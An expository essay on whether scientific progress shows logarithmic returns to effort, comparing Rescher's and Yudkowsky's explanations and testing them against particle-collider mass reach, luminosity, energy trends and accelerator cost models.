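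Historians can check the fixed ratio of costs between generations against the prices of real machines, but the fixed number of findings is harder to defend. Rescher thinks that nature's processes are uniform across these ranges, but he doesn't specify the scale. If they are uniform across orders of magnitude of energy, each generation brings the same number of findings. If they are uniform across energy itself, each tenfold extension contains ten times as many new phenomena as the last but costs only five times as much, so returns increase. The processes could also be unevenly distributed, in which case scientists might pay for a generation of instruments and find nothing.

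Instruments get cheaper, too. Rescher mentions the emanation electroscope, a device from around 1900 for measuring how fast a radioactive gas loses its activity. At first only research laboratories had one. By the mid-1930s graduate students were learning on it, and eventually high schools began to buy a cheap model. He tells the story to show that researchers must keep advancing, but it also suggests that moving to the next generation of instruments costs less for those who wait. A lower cost ratio makes *a* larger without changing the shape of the curve.

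He adds that physical limits, such as the speed of light and absolute zero, make each further step harder. The speed of light is a poor example for particle physics, because a particle's energy can rise without limit as its speed approaches that of light.

Cotton-Barratt thinks the instrument model fits only fairly restricted domains. Yudkowsky suggests that these are easy to recognise by how tightly machine time is scheduled. Most laboratories close at night so that people can sleep, which implies that the researchers set the pace, but at an accelerator or a large telescope every minute of machine time is scheduled. He sees no obvious way for faster-thinking physicists to speed up particle physics, though cleverer ones might get more out of the data they already have.

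### Adding people

Each scientist could also achieve less than before even if the problems got no harder. Yudkowsky argues that science "scales ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists. In 2013, it seemed to him that the world had changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though the later period had vastly more scientists. He admitted that he knew most fields only from a distance.

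Yudkowsky illustrates this with a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a "World Team" of over fifty thousand people, who chose their moves by vote over the internet, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. The team played far better than any of its members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. A member who had analysed a position had to describe their understanding to the others in words, and couldn't copy it directly into their heads. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which weakens the example considerably.

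Yudkowsky suspects that logarithmic returns in science have several causes. Discoveries build on earlier discoveries, so once the best-placed people are working on the next step, newcomers may have little to do except wait. If Planck was right that a new theory wins only when its opponents die, hiring more young scientists won't make it win sooner. Yudkowsky also has a "hero theory", in which an organisation has room for one to five people who matter, and everyone else senses this and stops trying. He concedes that its mechanism is not overwhelmingly plausible and that the sociology of science isn't his field.

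Crowding can produce a logarithmic curve even if discoveries don't get harder. In an extreme case, a field makes one discovery a year regardless of its size. If effort grows by 5 percent a year, cumulative effort doubles every 14 years, so the field makes 14 discoveries per doubling. The slope of the curve depends on how fast effort grows. At 10 percent a year, the field would make only seven discoveries per doubling.

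Inefficiencies can have this effect only if they take a larger share of effort as a field grows, and many on Yudkowsky's list don't. Scientists sleep, spend years in school and lose part of each day to other business, but these losses reduce useful effort by the same factor in small and large fields, so in the formula they change b but not a.

Yudkowsky calls the rival view, that problems are getting harder, the most charitable interpretation, but he is bothered by the coincidence it requires. For progress to be steady, fields would have to add scientists at just the pace needed to offset the rising difficulty. A company like Intel might plan that, but nobody plans it for science as a whole. If returns are logarithmic, effort growing at any steady rate gives steady progress, so no coincidence is needed.

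Slate Star Codex considers three explanations for falling output per researcher (too few geniuses, bad institutions and a shortage of easy discoveries) and accepts only the last. An alchemist discovered phosphorus in the 1670s by studying his own urine. To discover element 117, an international team needed a rare isotope from Tennessee, a reactor and an accelerator in two Russian cities, and a worldwide group of theorists to interpret the data. The blog also estimates that ancient Greece had about a thousandth as many scientists as the modern West, and doubts that modern scientists make a thousand times as many great discoveries. If institutions were the reason for the decline, they would have had to deteriorate in every field since classical Athens. The computer science blog Computational Complexity (2021) is less ready to dismiss institutions as a cause, though it agrees that the easy results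 in its own field are gone.

The comparison with Athens is a good argument against the claim that institutions have become worse, but not against Yudkowsky's claim that additional people contribute little under human institutions generally. If great discoveries came at a fixed rate per century regardless of the number of people, the comparison between Athens and the modern world would look the same.

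Sport is better evidence for Slate Star Codex's argument. The world had two local marathons in 1900 and now has more than 800, and its population has grown fivefold, yet record times have improved at a steady or declining rate. Runners don't apply for grants or wait for one another's results, so crowding can't be the reason. The fastest runner is the best of many draws, and the best draw improves slowly as the number of draws grows, however well the sport is organised.

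### Harder problems or too many people

Jones's model has a separate parameter for each explanation. It assumes that R researchers who have already evaluated n ingredients add new ones at a rate proportional to R^λ × n^φ. If λ is below one, researchers get in each other's way, which Jones calls "stepping on toes". If φ is below zero, past work has used up opportunities, which he calls "fishing out". When R grows steadily, n ends up growing λ/(1 − φ) times as fast as R, so data from such a period can be used to estimate only that ratio, not λ and φ separately. For example, a field with only crowding (λ = 1/2, φ = 0) and a field with only depletion (λ = 1, φ = −1) both grow half as fast as their workforce. Rescher's figures show smooth growth in the number of scientists for most of the twentieth century, so data from that period can't easily separate the two effects.

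The two explanations predict different outcomes when hiring stops. A crowded field keeps producing at the same rate indefinitely, while yearly output in a depleted field falls as one over the square root of time, or faster under the strict logarithmic law. A sudden expansion also helps distinguish them. Doubling the staff at first doubles output in a field slowed only by hard problems, but raises it much less in a field that is already crowded.

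The answer matters for AI because the four mechanisms based on difficulty would also apply to AI researchers. They would face the same spread of problems, the same odds and the same need for instruments, though they might move along the curve much faster. Crowding might not apply to them. Yudkowsky points out that AI systems could copy skills directly, and he sees no reason why they would inherit the troubles of human bureaucracy, but he makes an exception for discoveries that depend on earlier ones. If that dependence is what holds science back, running more AI systems in parallel would help little more than hiring more people, although systems that think faster could still finish each step sooner. The forum post *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* asks whether returns are logarithmic even for a single system that spends longer on one problem, with no colleagues to get in its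 way.

Measuring effort in trials instead of people avoids much of the difficulty. The Barbados breeders went from needing 1,800 seedlings per successful variety to needing 2,700, and poor communication among scientists is unlikely to explain that increase. If discoveries per trial hold steady in a field while discoveries per researcher fall, the organisation of research is the more likely cause. In particle physics the natural trial is a collision, and physicists can calculate how many collisions a discovery takes without knowing how many researchers are involved.

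## How much further a collider sees with more data

A collider's mass reach is the mass of the heaviest new particle it could detect with a given amount of data. For a proton collider of fixed energy, each tenfold increase in data raises the mass reach by roughly the same number of TeV. If effort is measured in collisions, mass reach therefore grows roughly logarithmically with effort, a relationship that theorists have calculated from the structure of the proton.

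### Why heavy particles are rare

The quarks and gluons inside a proton, which physicists call partons, share its energy. When two protons collide, a heavy new particle usually forms when a parton from one hits a parton from the other, so most of the collision energy goes unused. If the two partons carry fractions x₁ and x₂ of their protons' energy, the energy available for the new particle is √(x₁x₂) times the collision energy. At the LHC's 13.6 TeV, two partons with a tenth each can make a particle of at most 1.36 TeV. To make one of 6.8 TeV, they would need about half each.

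Partons that carry so much of the energy are scarce. In *Physics Opportunities of a 100 TeV Proton-Proton Collider*, Arkani-Hamed, Han and colleagues (2015) write the cross section of a process as the product of two factors. The parton luminosity measures how often two partons meet with enough energy, and the parton-level cross section measures how likely they are to make the particle once they meet. The parton-level cross section falls as one over the square of the energy, so doubling the mass cuts it to a quarter. The parton luminosity falls much faster, especially near the top of the energy range.

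ATLAS's *Search for new high-mass phenomena in the dilepton final state* (2017) shows the effect in real data. It sorted pairs of electrons by their combined mass, using 36.1 inverse femtobarns of collisions at 13 TeV. About 12.4 million pairs had a mass between 0.08 and 0.12 TeV, where the Z boson produces most of them. There were 209 pairs between 0.9 and 1.2 TeV, 61 between 1.2 and 1.8 TeV, ten between 1.8 and 3 TeV, and none above 3 TeV.

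### Ten times the data, 7 TeV

In *Luminosity goals for a 100-TeV PP collider* (2015), Hinchliffe, Kotwal and colleagues worked out what this means for a proton collider with a collision energy of 100 TeV, about seven times the LHC's. CERN is studying such a machine, but nobody has built one. Their main test particle is the W′ ("W prime"), a hypothetical heavier copy of the W boson with the same interactions. Physicists use it as a benchmark because the calculations are simple.

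They required the collider to produce 100 W′ bosons, of which about 20 would decay into electrons or muons that stand out clearly in the detector. Then they calculated how much data this takes for each possible mass. With 10 inverse attobarns, the reach is about 40 TeV. Anywhere between 0.1 and 1,000 inverse attobarns, ten times the data adds about 7 TeV:

M(L) − M(L₀) ≈ 7 TeV × log₁₀(L/L₀)

Here M(L) is the mass reach at integrated luminosity L. Rizzo (2015), in *Mass Reach Scaling for Future Hadron Colliders*, gives similar figures for the same particle, with a reach of 39.1 TeV at 10 inverse attobarns and another 7.6 TeV for each tenfold increase in luminosity. In the earlier notation, K = a ln(E) + b, the output K is the mass reach, the effort E is the integrated luminosity, and a is about 3 TeV.

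Searching for heavier particles with more data is a case of keeping the best of many tries. Each collision is a random draw, and its value is the energy of the two colliding partons. The best value grows as a plain logarithm of the number of collisions only if the tail of the distribution is nearly exponential. Physicists have measured how partons share the proton's energy well enough to calculate this tail. At around 40 TeV, the rate of W′ production falls by a factor of ten for every 7 TeV of extra mass, which is close to exponential.

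### Where the logarithm holds

An appendix by Hinchliffe and colleagues explains the law with a short scaling argument. Let s be the square of the collision energy and let τ = M²/s, so that a 40 TeV particle at a 100 TeV collider has τ = 0.16. Suppose the parton luminosity falls as 1/τⁿ for some power n, and the parton-level cross section falls as 1/M². The number of particles produced is then

N ∝ L × (1/τⁿ) × (1/M²)

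On a fixed machine τ is proportional to M², so N is proportional to L/M^(2n+2). If a discovery always takes the same number of particles, M^(2n+2) must grow in proportion to L, which gives

M ∝ L^(1/(2n+2))

This is a power law with a very small exponent. For the W′ at around 40 TeV, n is about 5.5, so the exponent is 1/13 and ten times the data multiplies the reach by 1.19. The logarithm comes from an approximation in the next step. When the exponent is small, the ratio M₂/M₁ is close to 1 + ln(L₂/L₁)/(2n+2), and therefore

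M₂ − M₁ ≈ [M₁/(2n+2)] × ln(L₂/L₁)

With M₁ = 40 TeV, the bracket is 40/13, or 3.1 TeV, and a tenfold increase in data adds 7.1 TeV. The power law gives 7.8 TeV, so the approximation loses little accuracy over one factor of ten.

It might seem that the true law is the power law and that the logarithm is only a convenience. But n is not constant. It rises with mass, from about 3 at 20 TeV to 5.5 at 40 TeV, because energetic partons become scarce faster and faster. With a fixed exponent of 1/13, the steps would keep growing, from 7.8 TeV to 9.3 TeV and so on. The rise in n shrinks the exponent and holds the steps down. Between 20 and 40 TeV, M doubles while 2n + 2 goes from 8 to 13, so the approximate step grows only from about 5.5 to 7 TeV. Where 2n + 2 grows in proportion to the mass, the steps are equal and the law is exactly logarithmic. (The argument is rough at the low end. In the full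 calculation, ten times the data takes the reach from 20 to 28 TeV, a larger step than 5.5.)

The logarithm must also fail at high masses, because a 100 TeV collider can't make a particle heavier than 100 TeV. If its reach started at 40 TeV and grew by 7 TeV with each tenfold increase in data, it would pass that limit after nine increases. The gain in a single machine's reach from each tenfold increase should therefore grow for light particles, stay roughly equal in the middle of the machine's range and shrink near the limit.

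Rizzo supplies the figures to check this. He calculated the mass at which a 100 TeV collider would produce 100 events of each of several hypothetical kinds, with four different amounts of data. Masses in the table are in TeV, and the column headings give the amount of data in inverse attobarns.

| Hypothetical particle | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
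| Heavy lepton | 0.400 | 0.625 | 0.904 | 1.218 | 0.225, 0.279, 0.314 |
| Leptoquark | 6.60 | 8.97 | 11.70 | 14.70 | 2.37, 2.73, 3.00 |
| Heavy quark | 9.42 | 12.40 | 15.57 | 18.82 | 2.98, 3.17, 3.25 |
| Excited quark | 36.1 | 44.7 | 52.8 | 60.3 | 8.6, 8.1, 7.5 |
| Microscopic black hole | 47.3 | 54.7 | 61.6 | 67.9 | 7.4, 6.9, 6.3 |

(A leptoquark would turn quarks into leptons, and an excited quark would be a heavier state of an ordinary one.)

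The rows run from particles that need little of the collision energy to particles that need most of it. Colliders make heavy leptons, leptoquarks and heavy quarks in pairs, so the energy required is twice the mass. A pair of heavy leptons needs only 1 or 2 percent of the 100 TeV, and the last step is 40 percent larger than the first. A pair of heavy quarks needs 19 to 38 percent, and the steps are nearly equal. Excited quarks and black holes need 36 to 68 percent, and their steps shrink.

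A logarithmic curve through the first and last heavy-quark figures predicts 12.55 and 15.69 TeV for the two in between, both within about 1 percent of Rizzo's values. A power law through the same endpoints is about 4 percent too low. For leptoquarks and heavy leptons, the calculated values lie about midway between the two curves. So the logarithm is a good approximation when making the particle takes roughly a fifth to a half of the collision energy. The W′ is in that range, and its steps are 7.5 and 7.6 TeV.

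Rizzo uses 100 events as a standard for comparison, but that many would not always be enough for a discovery. Heavy leptons in particular would be hard to pick out from ordinary pairs of W bosons, so finding one would probably take more data than the table suggests.

### The LHC's own record

The usual benchmark at the LHC is the Z′, a hypothetical heavier copy of the Z boson. Hinchliffe and colleagues quote projections that the CMS and ATLAS experiments made in 2013 for collisions at 14 TeV. CMS expected to be able to discover a Z′ of up to 5.1 TeV with 300 inverse femtobarns of data and up to 6.2 TeV with 3,000. ATLAS expected the mass below which it could rule out a Z′, if none appeared, to rise from 6.5 to 7.8 TeV. These increases of 1.1 and 1.3 TeV are 8 and 9 percent of the collision energy, close to the 7 percent for the W′ at 100 TeV.

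In their view, the LHC would have almost exhausted its potential after 300 inverse femtobarns if judged only by the heaviest particle it could find. The main reasons for collecting ten times more data were to study the Higgs boson and to look for elusive signals at lower masses.

The LHC's results since then provide a test. With 3.2 fb⁻¹ of data from 2015, ATLAS ruled out a Z′ below 3.4 TeV. With 36.1 fb⁻¹ it raised the limit to 4.5 TeV, and *Search for high-mass dilepton resonances using 139 fb⁻¹ of pp collision data* (2019) raised it again to 5.1 TeV. All of these collisions were at 13 TeV. For each tenfold increase in data, the limit rose by 1.05 TeV over the first interval and by 1.02 TeV over the second.

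The agreement is partly luck. ATLAS rounds its limits to the nearest 0.1 TeV, and the 2019 search also benefited from better software for reconstructing electrons and muons. A power law through the first and last points would put the middle one at 4.4 TeV instead of 4.5, so three points aren't enough to distinguish the curves.

The newest result, from ATLAS's *Search for high-mass dilepton resonances in pp collisions* (2026), adds 165 inverse femtobarns collected at 13.6 TeV, for a total of 305, and sets a combined limit of 5.5 TeV. This fits the logarithmic law well. At the earlier pace, the extra data alone would have raised the limit from 5.1 to 5.45 TeV, and the higher energy should have added a little more, since it makes a 6 TeV Z′ about 20 percent more common. The 2013 projection was too high, at 6.5 TeV for almost the same amount of data. Collision energies lower than the projection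 assumed account for perhaps 0.3 TeV of the gap, so physicists predicted the gain from extra data better than they predicted the starting point.

Extending the mass reach by another 1 TeV would take about ten times the data in the 2026 search, roughly what the upgraded LHC should deliver in its lifetime. Raising the collision energy extends it much further. Quigg (2016), in *Future Colliders Symposium in Hong Kong*, estimates that if the upgraded LHC can find a W′ of up to 7 TeV, a 100 TeV collider with the same amount of data could find one of about 30 TeV. With ten times as much data, it could find one of close to 40 TeV.

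Recent planning studies for CERN's proposed collider, the FCC-hh, still use this kind of scaling. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) identifies beam energy as the main factor in mass reach. It finds that building the machine for 80 TeV instead of 100 would reduce the reach by 15 to 20 percent, while building it for 120 TeV would increase the reach by 10 to 15 percent. The appendix formula, with n = 5.5, gives a change of about 17 percent in each direction, which slightly overstates the gain at 120 TeV.

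*The FCC integrated programme* (2025) gives the current design a collision energy of 84.6 TeV and 30 inverse attobarns of data. *Can the FCC-hh prove the B-L gauge symmetry?* (2026) assumes 100 TeV and finds that a tenth of that data would be enough to discover one type of Z′ with a mass of up to 30 TeV. If the 7 TeV rule applies to this Z′, the full dataset would raise the reach to about 37 TeV.

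These figures also depend on what physicists assume about the particle. *Shortcomings of the squark simplified model* (2026) rescales an LHC limit to the FCC-hh for squarks, hypothetical partners of the quarks. The reach is 12 TeV under the usual simplified model and 19 or 20 TeV under more complete models. Hinchliffe and colleagues show that ten times as much data raises the reach for one kind of squark from 6 to 8 TeV. The choice of model can therefore matter more than a hundredfold increase in data.

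### Precision and rare decays

More data also makes measurements more precise. Random error shrinks as one over the square root of the amount of data, so precision grows much faster than logarithmically.

In *Highlights of the HL-LHC physics projections by ATLAS and CMS*, the ATLAS and CMS Collaborations (2025) forecast what the upgraded LHC will achieve with 2 and with 3 inverse attobarns of data per experiment. If only random error mattered, the extra data would shrink errors by a factor of √1.5, or 1.22. The expected error on the rate at which Higgs bosons decay into two muons falls from 7.1 to 5.9 percent, while the square-root rule would give 5.8 percent. The expected statistical significance of the signal for pairs of Higgs bosons rises from 6.0 to 7.2 standard deviations, while the rule would give 7.3. For decays into a Z boson and a photon, ATLAS's expected error falls from 21 to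 17 percent, in line with the rule, but the combined error of the two experiments falls only from 15 to 14 percent.

Precision improves with the square root of the amount of data only while random error is the main source of uncertainty. For most of the Higgs boson's interactions with other particles, the largest remaining uncertainty will be in the theoretical predictions, even though the forecasts assume that theorists will halve many of these uncertainties. More collisions will then barely improve precision until the theory improves.

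Better analysis can also substitute for more data. For the previous European planning exercise, physicists at the experiments expected a signal of 4 standard deviations for pairs of Higgs bosons from 3 inverse attobarns of data. They now expect more than 7 from the same amount, partly because neural networks have become better at identifying the sprays of particles that Higgs bosons produce. Under the square-root law, the same improvement would have required about three times the data. This supports Yudkowsky's suggestion that cleverer physicists might learn more from collisions they already have.

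Searches for very rare processes can benefit even more from extra data. If nothing else in the detector looks like the process, a handful of events is enough to establish it, so a process ten times rarer can be detected with ten times the data, and returns do not diminish. Hinchliffe and colleagues mention certain forbidden decays of the top quark as a possible example. If there is a large background of similar-looking events, sensitivity improves only as the square root of the amount of data, because the signal grows in proportion to the data while random fluctuations in the background grow as its square root.

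Ten times the data from the same machine can therefore reveal processes ten times rarer, make random errors about three times smaller and extend the reach for a W′ by about 20 percent. The W′ search is nearly free of background, so the smallest cross section it can detect shrinks in proportion to the data. Its returns become logarithmic only when physicists convert that cross section into a mass, because the cross section falls almost exponentially as the mass rises. As with computer chips, the shape of the curve depends on the unit of output, in this case cross section or mass.

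### Reach and discovery

The mass-reach law describes which particles a collider of fixed energy could detect if they existed, not which it will find. As ATLAS's data grew from 3.2 to 305 inverse femtobarns, its lower limit on the Z′ mass rose from 3.4 to 5.5 TeV, but it found no Z′. Arkani-Hamed and colleagues, who argue strongly for a 100 TeV collider, say there is no guarantee that it would produce new particles. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* says that no specific model requires the heavy particles it considers to be within reach of an 80, 100 or 120 TeV machine.

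Physicists were in a better position with the top quark and the Higgs boson. They knew roughly where to look, and accelerator designers could work out how much data the Tevatron and the LHC would need to collect.

Without such a target, a forecast of discoveries needs an assumption about how the masses of undiscovered particles are distributed. If there were one new particle for every 7 TeV, the 100 TeV collider would find one more each time its data grew tenfold, and discoveries would also follow the logarithmic law. If the particles were instead spread evenly across factors of ten in mass, the number found would grow as the logarithm of the reach, and so as the logarithm of the logarithm of the data. Extending the reach from 40 to 47 TeV would then add 7 percent of the particles expected in a tenfold range of mass, and extending it from 47 to 54 TeV would add 6 percent. The known quarks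 and charged leptons look more evenly spread across factors of ten than evenly spaced in TeV, since the heaviest, the top quark, has more than 300,000 times the mass of the lightest, the electron.

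## Accelerator energy and what it costs

Raising the collision energy extends a collider's mass reach much further than collecting more data does, but it usually requires a new machine. Physicists have built increasingly high-energy accelerators since the late 1920s, and for about sixty years the record energy grew exponentially.

### The Livingston plot

The American physicist M. Stanley Livingston helped build the first cyclotron, a circular accelerator about four inches across that ran in Berkeley in 1931. He later plotted the beam energy of each new accelerator against the year it started up. With energy on a logarithmic scale, the record machines lay close to a straight line. Livingston and J. P. Blewett wrote in a 1962 book that beam energy rose tenfold every six years, as quoted by the blogger beamjockey (2009) in *A New Dot on the Livingston Curve*.

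No single kind of accelerator could have kept that up. *Livingston plot*, an article in the particle-physics magazine Symmetry, lists the technologies in order. In 1928 Rolf Wideröe used an alternating voltage to push ions down an 88-centimetre glass tube. A cyclotron bends the particles into a spiral, so they cross the same electric field many times. It stops working well near the speed of light, where particles gain energy but barely speed up, and so fall out of step with the field. In the 1940s engineers got around this by varying the field's frequency, and then by building synchrotrons, which strengthen their magnets as the particles gain energy to keep them on a fixed circle. In the 1950s better focusing made large rings possible, and from the 1960s physicists collided two beams head-on. Each method ran into practical limits and another took over, much as Rescher described for discoveries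 at successive levels of research technology.

Colliders stay on Livingston's line only because of the unit. Early accelerators fired a beam at a stationary target, which wastes most of the energy on carrying the debris forward. If the beam has energy E and the target particles have mass m, Shiltsev (2023), in *Ultimate Colliders*, gives the collision energy as √(2Emc²), so a hundred times the beam energy yields only ten times the collision energy. Two equal beams meeting head-on yield the full 2E. Modern versions of the plot therefore list each collider by the beam energy that a fixed-target machine would need to match it. For the LHC's 13.6 TeV this is 13.6² divided by twice the proton's 0.00094 TeV, or nearly 100,000 TeV. (Symmetry at first printed the plot without explaining the unit and had to add a correction.)

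The converted energy grows as the square of the collision energy, so a tenfold rise every six years on the plot corresponds to a tenfold rise in collision energy every twelve years. The slower rate is the relevant one for finding heavier particles.

In *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in accelerator energy. It took data points from a chart in a Cornell University accelerator course and converted them from the fixed-target unit into particle energy and collision energy, because its researchers were unsure why physicists prefer that unit. It modelled each series as a single exponential trend and found no advance equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. So even the switch to colliding beams, which removed the square root from the formula for collision energy, did not produce a large jump. A test for sudden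 advances can't detect a slowdown, however, and progress had slowed severely by 2020.

### Falling off the line

The table lists proton colliders that have held the energy record, with the highest collision energy each reached, and one proposed successor.

| Collider | Started | Collision energy (TeV) |
|---|---|---|
| Intersecting Storage Rings, CERN | 1971 | 0.063 |
| Proton–antiproton collider, CERN | 1981 | 0.91 |
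| Tevatron, Fermilab | 1987 | 1.96 |
| LHC, CERN | 2009 | 13.6 (from 2022) |
| FCC-hh, CERN (proposed) | mid-2070s | 85 |

Between the start of the first machine and the start of the Tevatron, the record rose 31-fold in 16 years, or tenfold every 11 years. The next sevenfold rise took 35 years, a pace of tenfold every 42 years. If CERN builds the FCC-hh on the current timetable, the next sixfold rise will take about half a century. Shiltsev (2015), in *Crystal Ball*, dates the slowdown to the early or mid-1990s. He adds that electron–positron colliders have even dropped in energy, because physicists wanted to use them to study rare processes.

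A forecast from 2000, just after the break, shows how large the shortfall has become. In *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale*, King fitted a straight line to the collision energies of past machines on a logarithmic scale and found a tenfold rise every 13 years. He then sketched five future colliders that would keep to the line until about 2041, when the energy available to the colliding constituents would reach 1,000 TeV. For protons he took this energy to be a sixth of the collision energy, because each parton carries only part of its proton's energy. An electron–positron collider was to start in 2009–11, a 4 TeV muon collider in 2012, a proton collider of 200 to 400 TeV in 2014–18, and a muon collider of 30 to 100 TeV in the 2020s. Nobody has built any of them. On King's line, the proton record for 2026 would be about 1,700 TeV, 125 times what the LHC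 has reached.

King offered a plausible scenario for a well-funded field, not a prediction, and he could already see the field falling behind it. On his trend line, the LHC, then due in 2005, should have had a collision energy of 42 TeV instead of 14 TeV.

Physicists had tried to build such a machine, the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, which would have reached 40 TeV, but the US Congress cancelled it in 1993, after construction had begun. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, recalls a "quiet sadness" at Fermilab a few years later. Two other proton colliders were also cancelled, Brookhaven's 0.4 TeV ISABELLE in 1983 and the Soviet Union's 6 TeV UNK in the early 1990s. Superconducting magnets were good enough for 40 TeV, so money and politics explain the slowdown at least as well as physics does.

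King also argued for measuring progress by the logarithm of energy, because he assumed that the ratios between particle masses matter more than the differences. He cited the spacing of the known particles. On a logarithmic scale, decades of exponential growth in energy amounted to a steady advance, which he admitted might depress accelerator builders. shminux made a similar claim 13 years later. King's horizontal axis is in years, however, so turning his result into a claim about effort requires knowing what the machines cost.

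### A formula for the price

Published prices of accelerators are hard to compare. European laboratories usually report little more than industrial contracts and the associated labour. The US Department of Energy also counts research, design, management, overheads and a reserve for surprises, which makes the same machine look 2 to 2.5 times as expensive. Shiltsev (2014), in *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators*, converted the costs of 17 large facilities to the American method and to 2014 dollars, and found that a short formula reproduces them to within about 30 percent:

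Cost = 2√(L/10 km) + β√(E/1 TeV) + 2√(P/100 MW)

The cost is in billions of dollars, L is the total length of tunnel, E is the collision energy (or the beam energy, if there is only one beam) and P is the electrical power the site needs. The coefficient β is 1 for ordinary magnets, 2 for superconducting magnets, 8 for ordinary accelerating cavities and 10 for superconducting ones. (A cavity is a metal chamber with an electric field that pushes particles forward.) A proton ring needs few cavities, because the particles pass through them on every lap, so most of its accelerator budget goes on magnets. In a linear collider, each particle passes through each cavity only once, so it needs them along its whole length.

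For a 100 TeV proton collider with 100 kilometres of tunnel and 400 megawatts of power, the three terms are $6.3 billion, $20 billion and $4 billion, for a total of about $30 billion. For the LHC, the formula gives $12 billion, while Shiltsev estimates that it actually cost $7 billion to $11 billion. He attributes such gaps to the reuse of existing facilities, and CERN already had the LHC's tunnel and the smaller accelerators that feed it.

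With an error of 30 percent either way, the top of the range is nearly twice the bottom. The evidence is also weakened because only seven of the 17 facilities were finished or under construction in 2014. The others were designs with estimated prices, apart from the abandoned American collider. Shiltsev also rounded the exponents. His best fits for tunnels and superconducting magnets, 0.55 and 0.46, are close to a square root, but the cost of power infrastructure rose roughly in proportion to the power, with an exponent of 1.0 ± 0.2.

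He has a sensible explanation for the overall pattern. Much of an accelerator's cost, including management, design work and the injectors, comes before the main machine reaches its first TeV, so the cost per TeV falls as the machine grows. Power stations show the same economy of scale, and in surveys of several hundred ordinary tunnels, cost rises with length to a power between 0.4 and 1. Planners seem to have found the formula good enough for rough estimates. Shiltsev (2019), in *Electron Lenses, Tevatron and Selected Topics in Accelerators*, reports that it was useful in the American and European strategy discussions of 2013 to 2019.

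### Energy per dollar

If tunnel length and power both grow in proportion to the collision energy E, all three cost terms grow as the square root of E, so energy grows as the square of cost. The table shows the 100 TeV machine scaled down and up on that assumption.

| Collision energy (TeV) | Tunnel (km) | Power (MW) | Cost ($ billion) | TeV per $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
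| 100 | 100 | 400 | 30.3 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 95.9 | 10.4 |

Doubling the budget quadruples the energy, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. But taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln E = 2 ln C + constant

where C is the cost. If progress is the logarithm of energy, as King argued, then each doubling of cost buys the same fixed step, and returns are logarithmic.

C is the price of one machine, whereas the logarithmic law is about cumulative effort. The difference hardly matters here. If each machine has ten times the energy of the last, it costs 3.2 times as much, and the whole series always costs about 1.5 times as much as the newest machine. Rescher's explanation of logarithmic returns depends on a fixed cost ratio between generations of instruments, which the formula gives when energy rises by the same factor each time.

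An older comparison shows energy growing more slowly with cost. According to *Future Colliders*, a survey from the 1990s, the effective energy of proton colliders rose as their length to the power 1.3, and the cost of a sample of machines rose as their length to the power 0.85. Energy therefore grows as cost to the power of about 1.5, so doubling the budget multiplies the energy by 2.9 instead of 4. If power infrastructure costs a fixed amount per megawatt, as Shiltsev's own fit suggests, the 1,000 TeV machine in the table would cost about $150 billion, though energy would still grow faster than cost.

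The last row is hypothetical in any case. Charged particles on a curved path lose energy by emitting light, called synchrotron radiation, and in 2015 Shiltsev ruled out proton rings above 100 TeV for that reason. King had put the limit at a few hundred TeV. A machine above these limits would have to be straight and would need a cheaper way to accelerate particles. In his 2014 paper, Shiltsev calculated that a 100 TeV collider only 10 kilometres long could cost $10 billion if β were about 0.6. Technologies that might reach that energy over such a short distance, such as plasma-wave acceleration, were then at least 30 to 100 times too expensive.

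Increasing returns also don't help much if the field can't afford the next machine. Shiltsev estimated the world's particle-physics budget at roughly $3 billion a year in 2014 and assumed that at most a third could go toward building one collider over about a decade, which limits the collider's cost to about $10 billion. Under the scaling in the table, that would pay for an 11 TeV proton collider, which is less energetic than the LHC. Keeping up with King's line would have required the price of the record machine to rise by 9 percent a year.

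With a constant construction budget of $1 billion a year, physicists would need about 10 years to pay for the first machine in the table, 30 for the second and 96 for the third. Each machine has ten times the energy of the one before and takes about three times as long to pay for. This is the "logarithmic retardation" Rescher predicted for a science on a fixed budget. The actual gaps between machines have also lengthened, though far less regularly, and the FCC-hh is still only a proposal.

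### Enough data for the energy

A more energetic collider also needs more data if its mass reach is to stay the same fraction of the collision energy, say half. The share of the proton's energy that each parton must carry is then unchanged, so the parton luminosity doesn't affect the scaling. But the parton-level cross section still falls as one over the square of the energy. To produce the same number of particles, the integrated luminosity has to grow as the square of the collision energy, so doubling the energy takes four times the data.

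Accelerator physicists have largely managed this so far. In *Ultimate Colliders*, Shiltsev finds that luminosity has risen by more than six orders of magnitude since the 1960s. Much of the gain came from improving machines already in operation. The upgraded Tevatron's luminosity rose about 40-fold through a long series of changes, each adding a few percent to the gains before it.

By the square rule, going from 14 TeV to the FCC-hh's 85 TeV would take about 37 times the data of the upgraded LHC, or 110 inverse attobarns. The current design aims for 30. By the scaling formula for the W′, this shortfall would reduce the machine's mass reach by about a tenth, because reach grows only logarithmically with the amount of data.

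King cites a rule of thumb from the 1980s that increasing luminosity tenfold helps as much as doubling the energy. The rule is much too optimistic for the heaviest particles. With the steepness that Hinchliffe and colleagues found for a W′ near 40 TeV, ten times the data is equivalent to only about 23 percent more energy. The rule suits lighter particles, for which partons are plentiful.

The square rule probably can't hold forever. If a site's power supply is fixed, a beam with more energy per particle must contain fewer particles, so luminosity falls as energy rises, even though experiments at higher energies need more of it. Shiltsev expects colliders of 300 to 1,000 TeV to face this problem, which would reduce their reach by far more than a tenth.

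### The machines on offer in 2026

CERN is currently paying for more data rather than higher energy. The upgraded LHC is due to run from 2030 to 2041 at 14 TeV, only 3 percent above its present energy. The Particle Data Group lists a planned 250 inverse femtobarns a year, so the upgraded collider would match everything the LHC has delivered so far in a little over two years.

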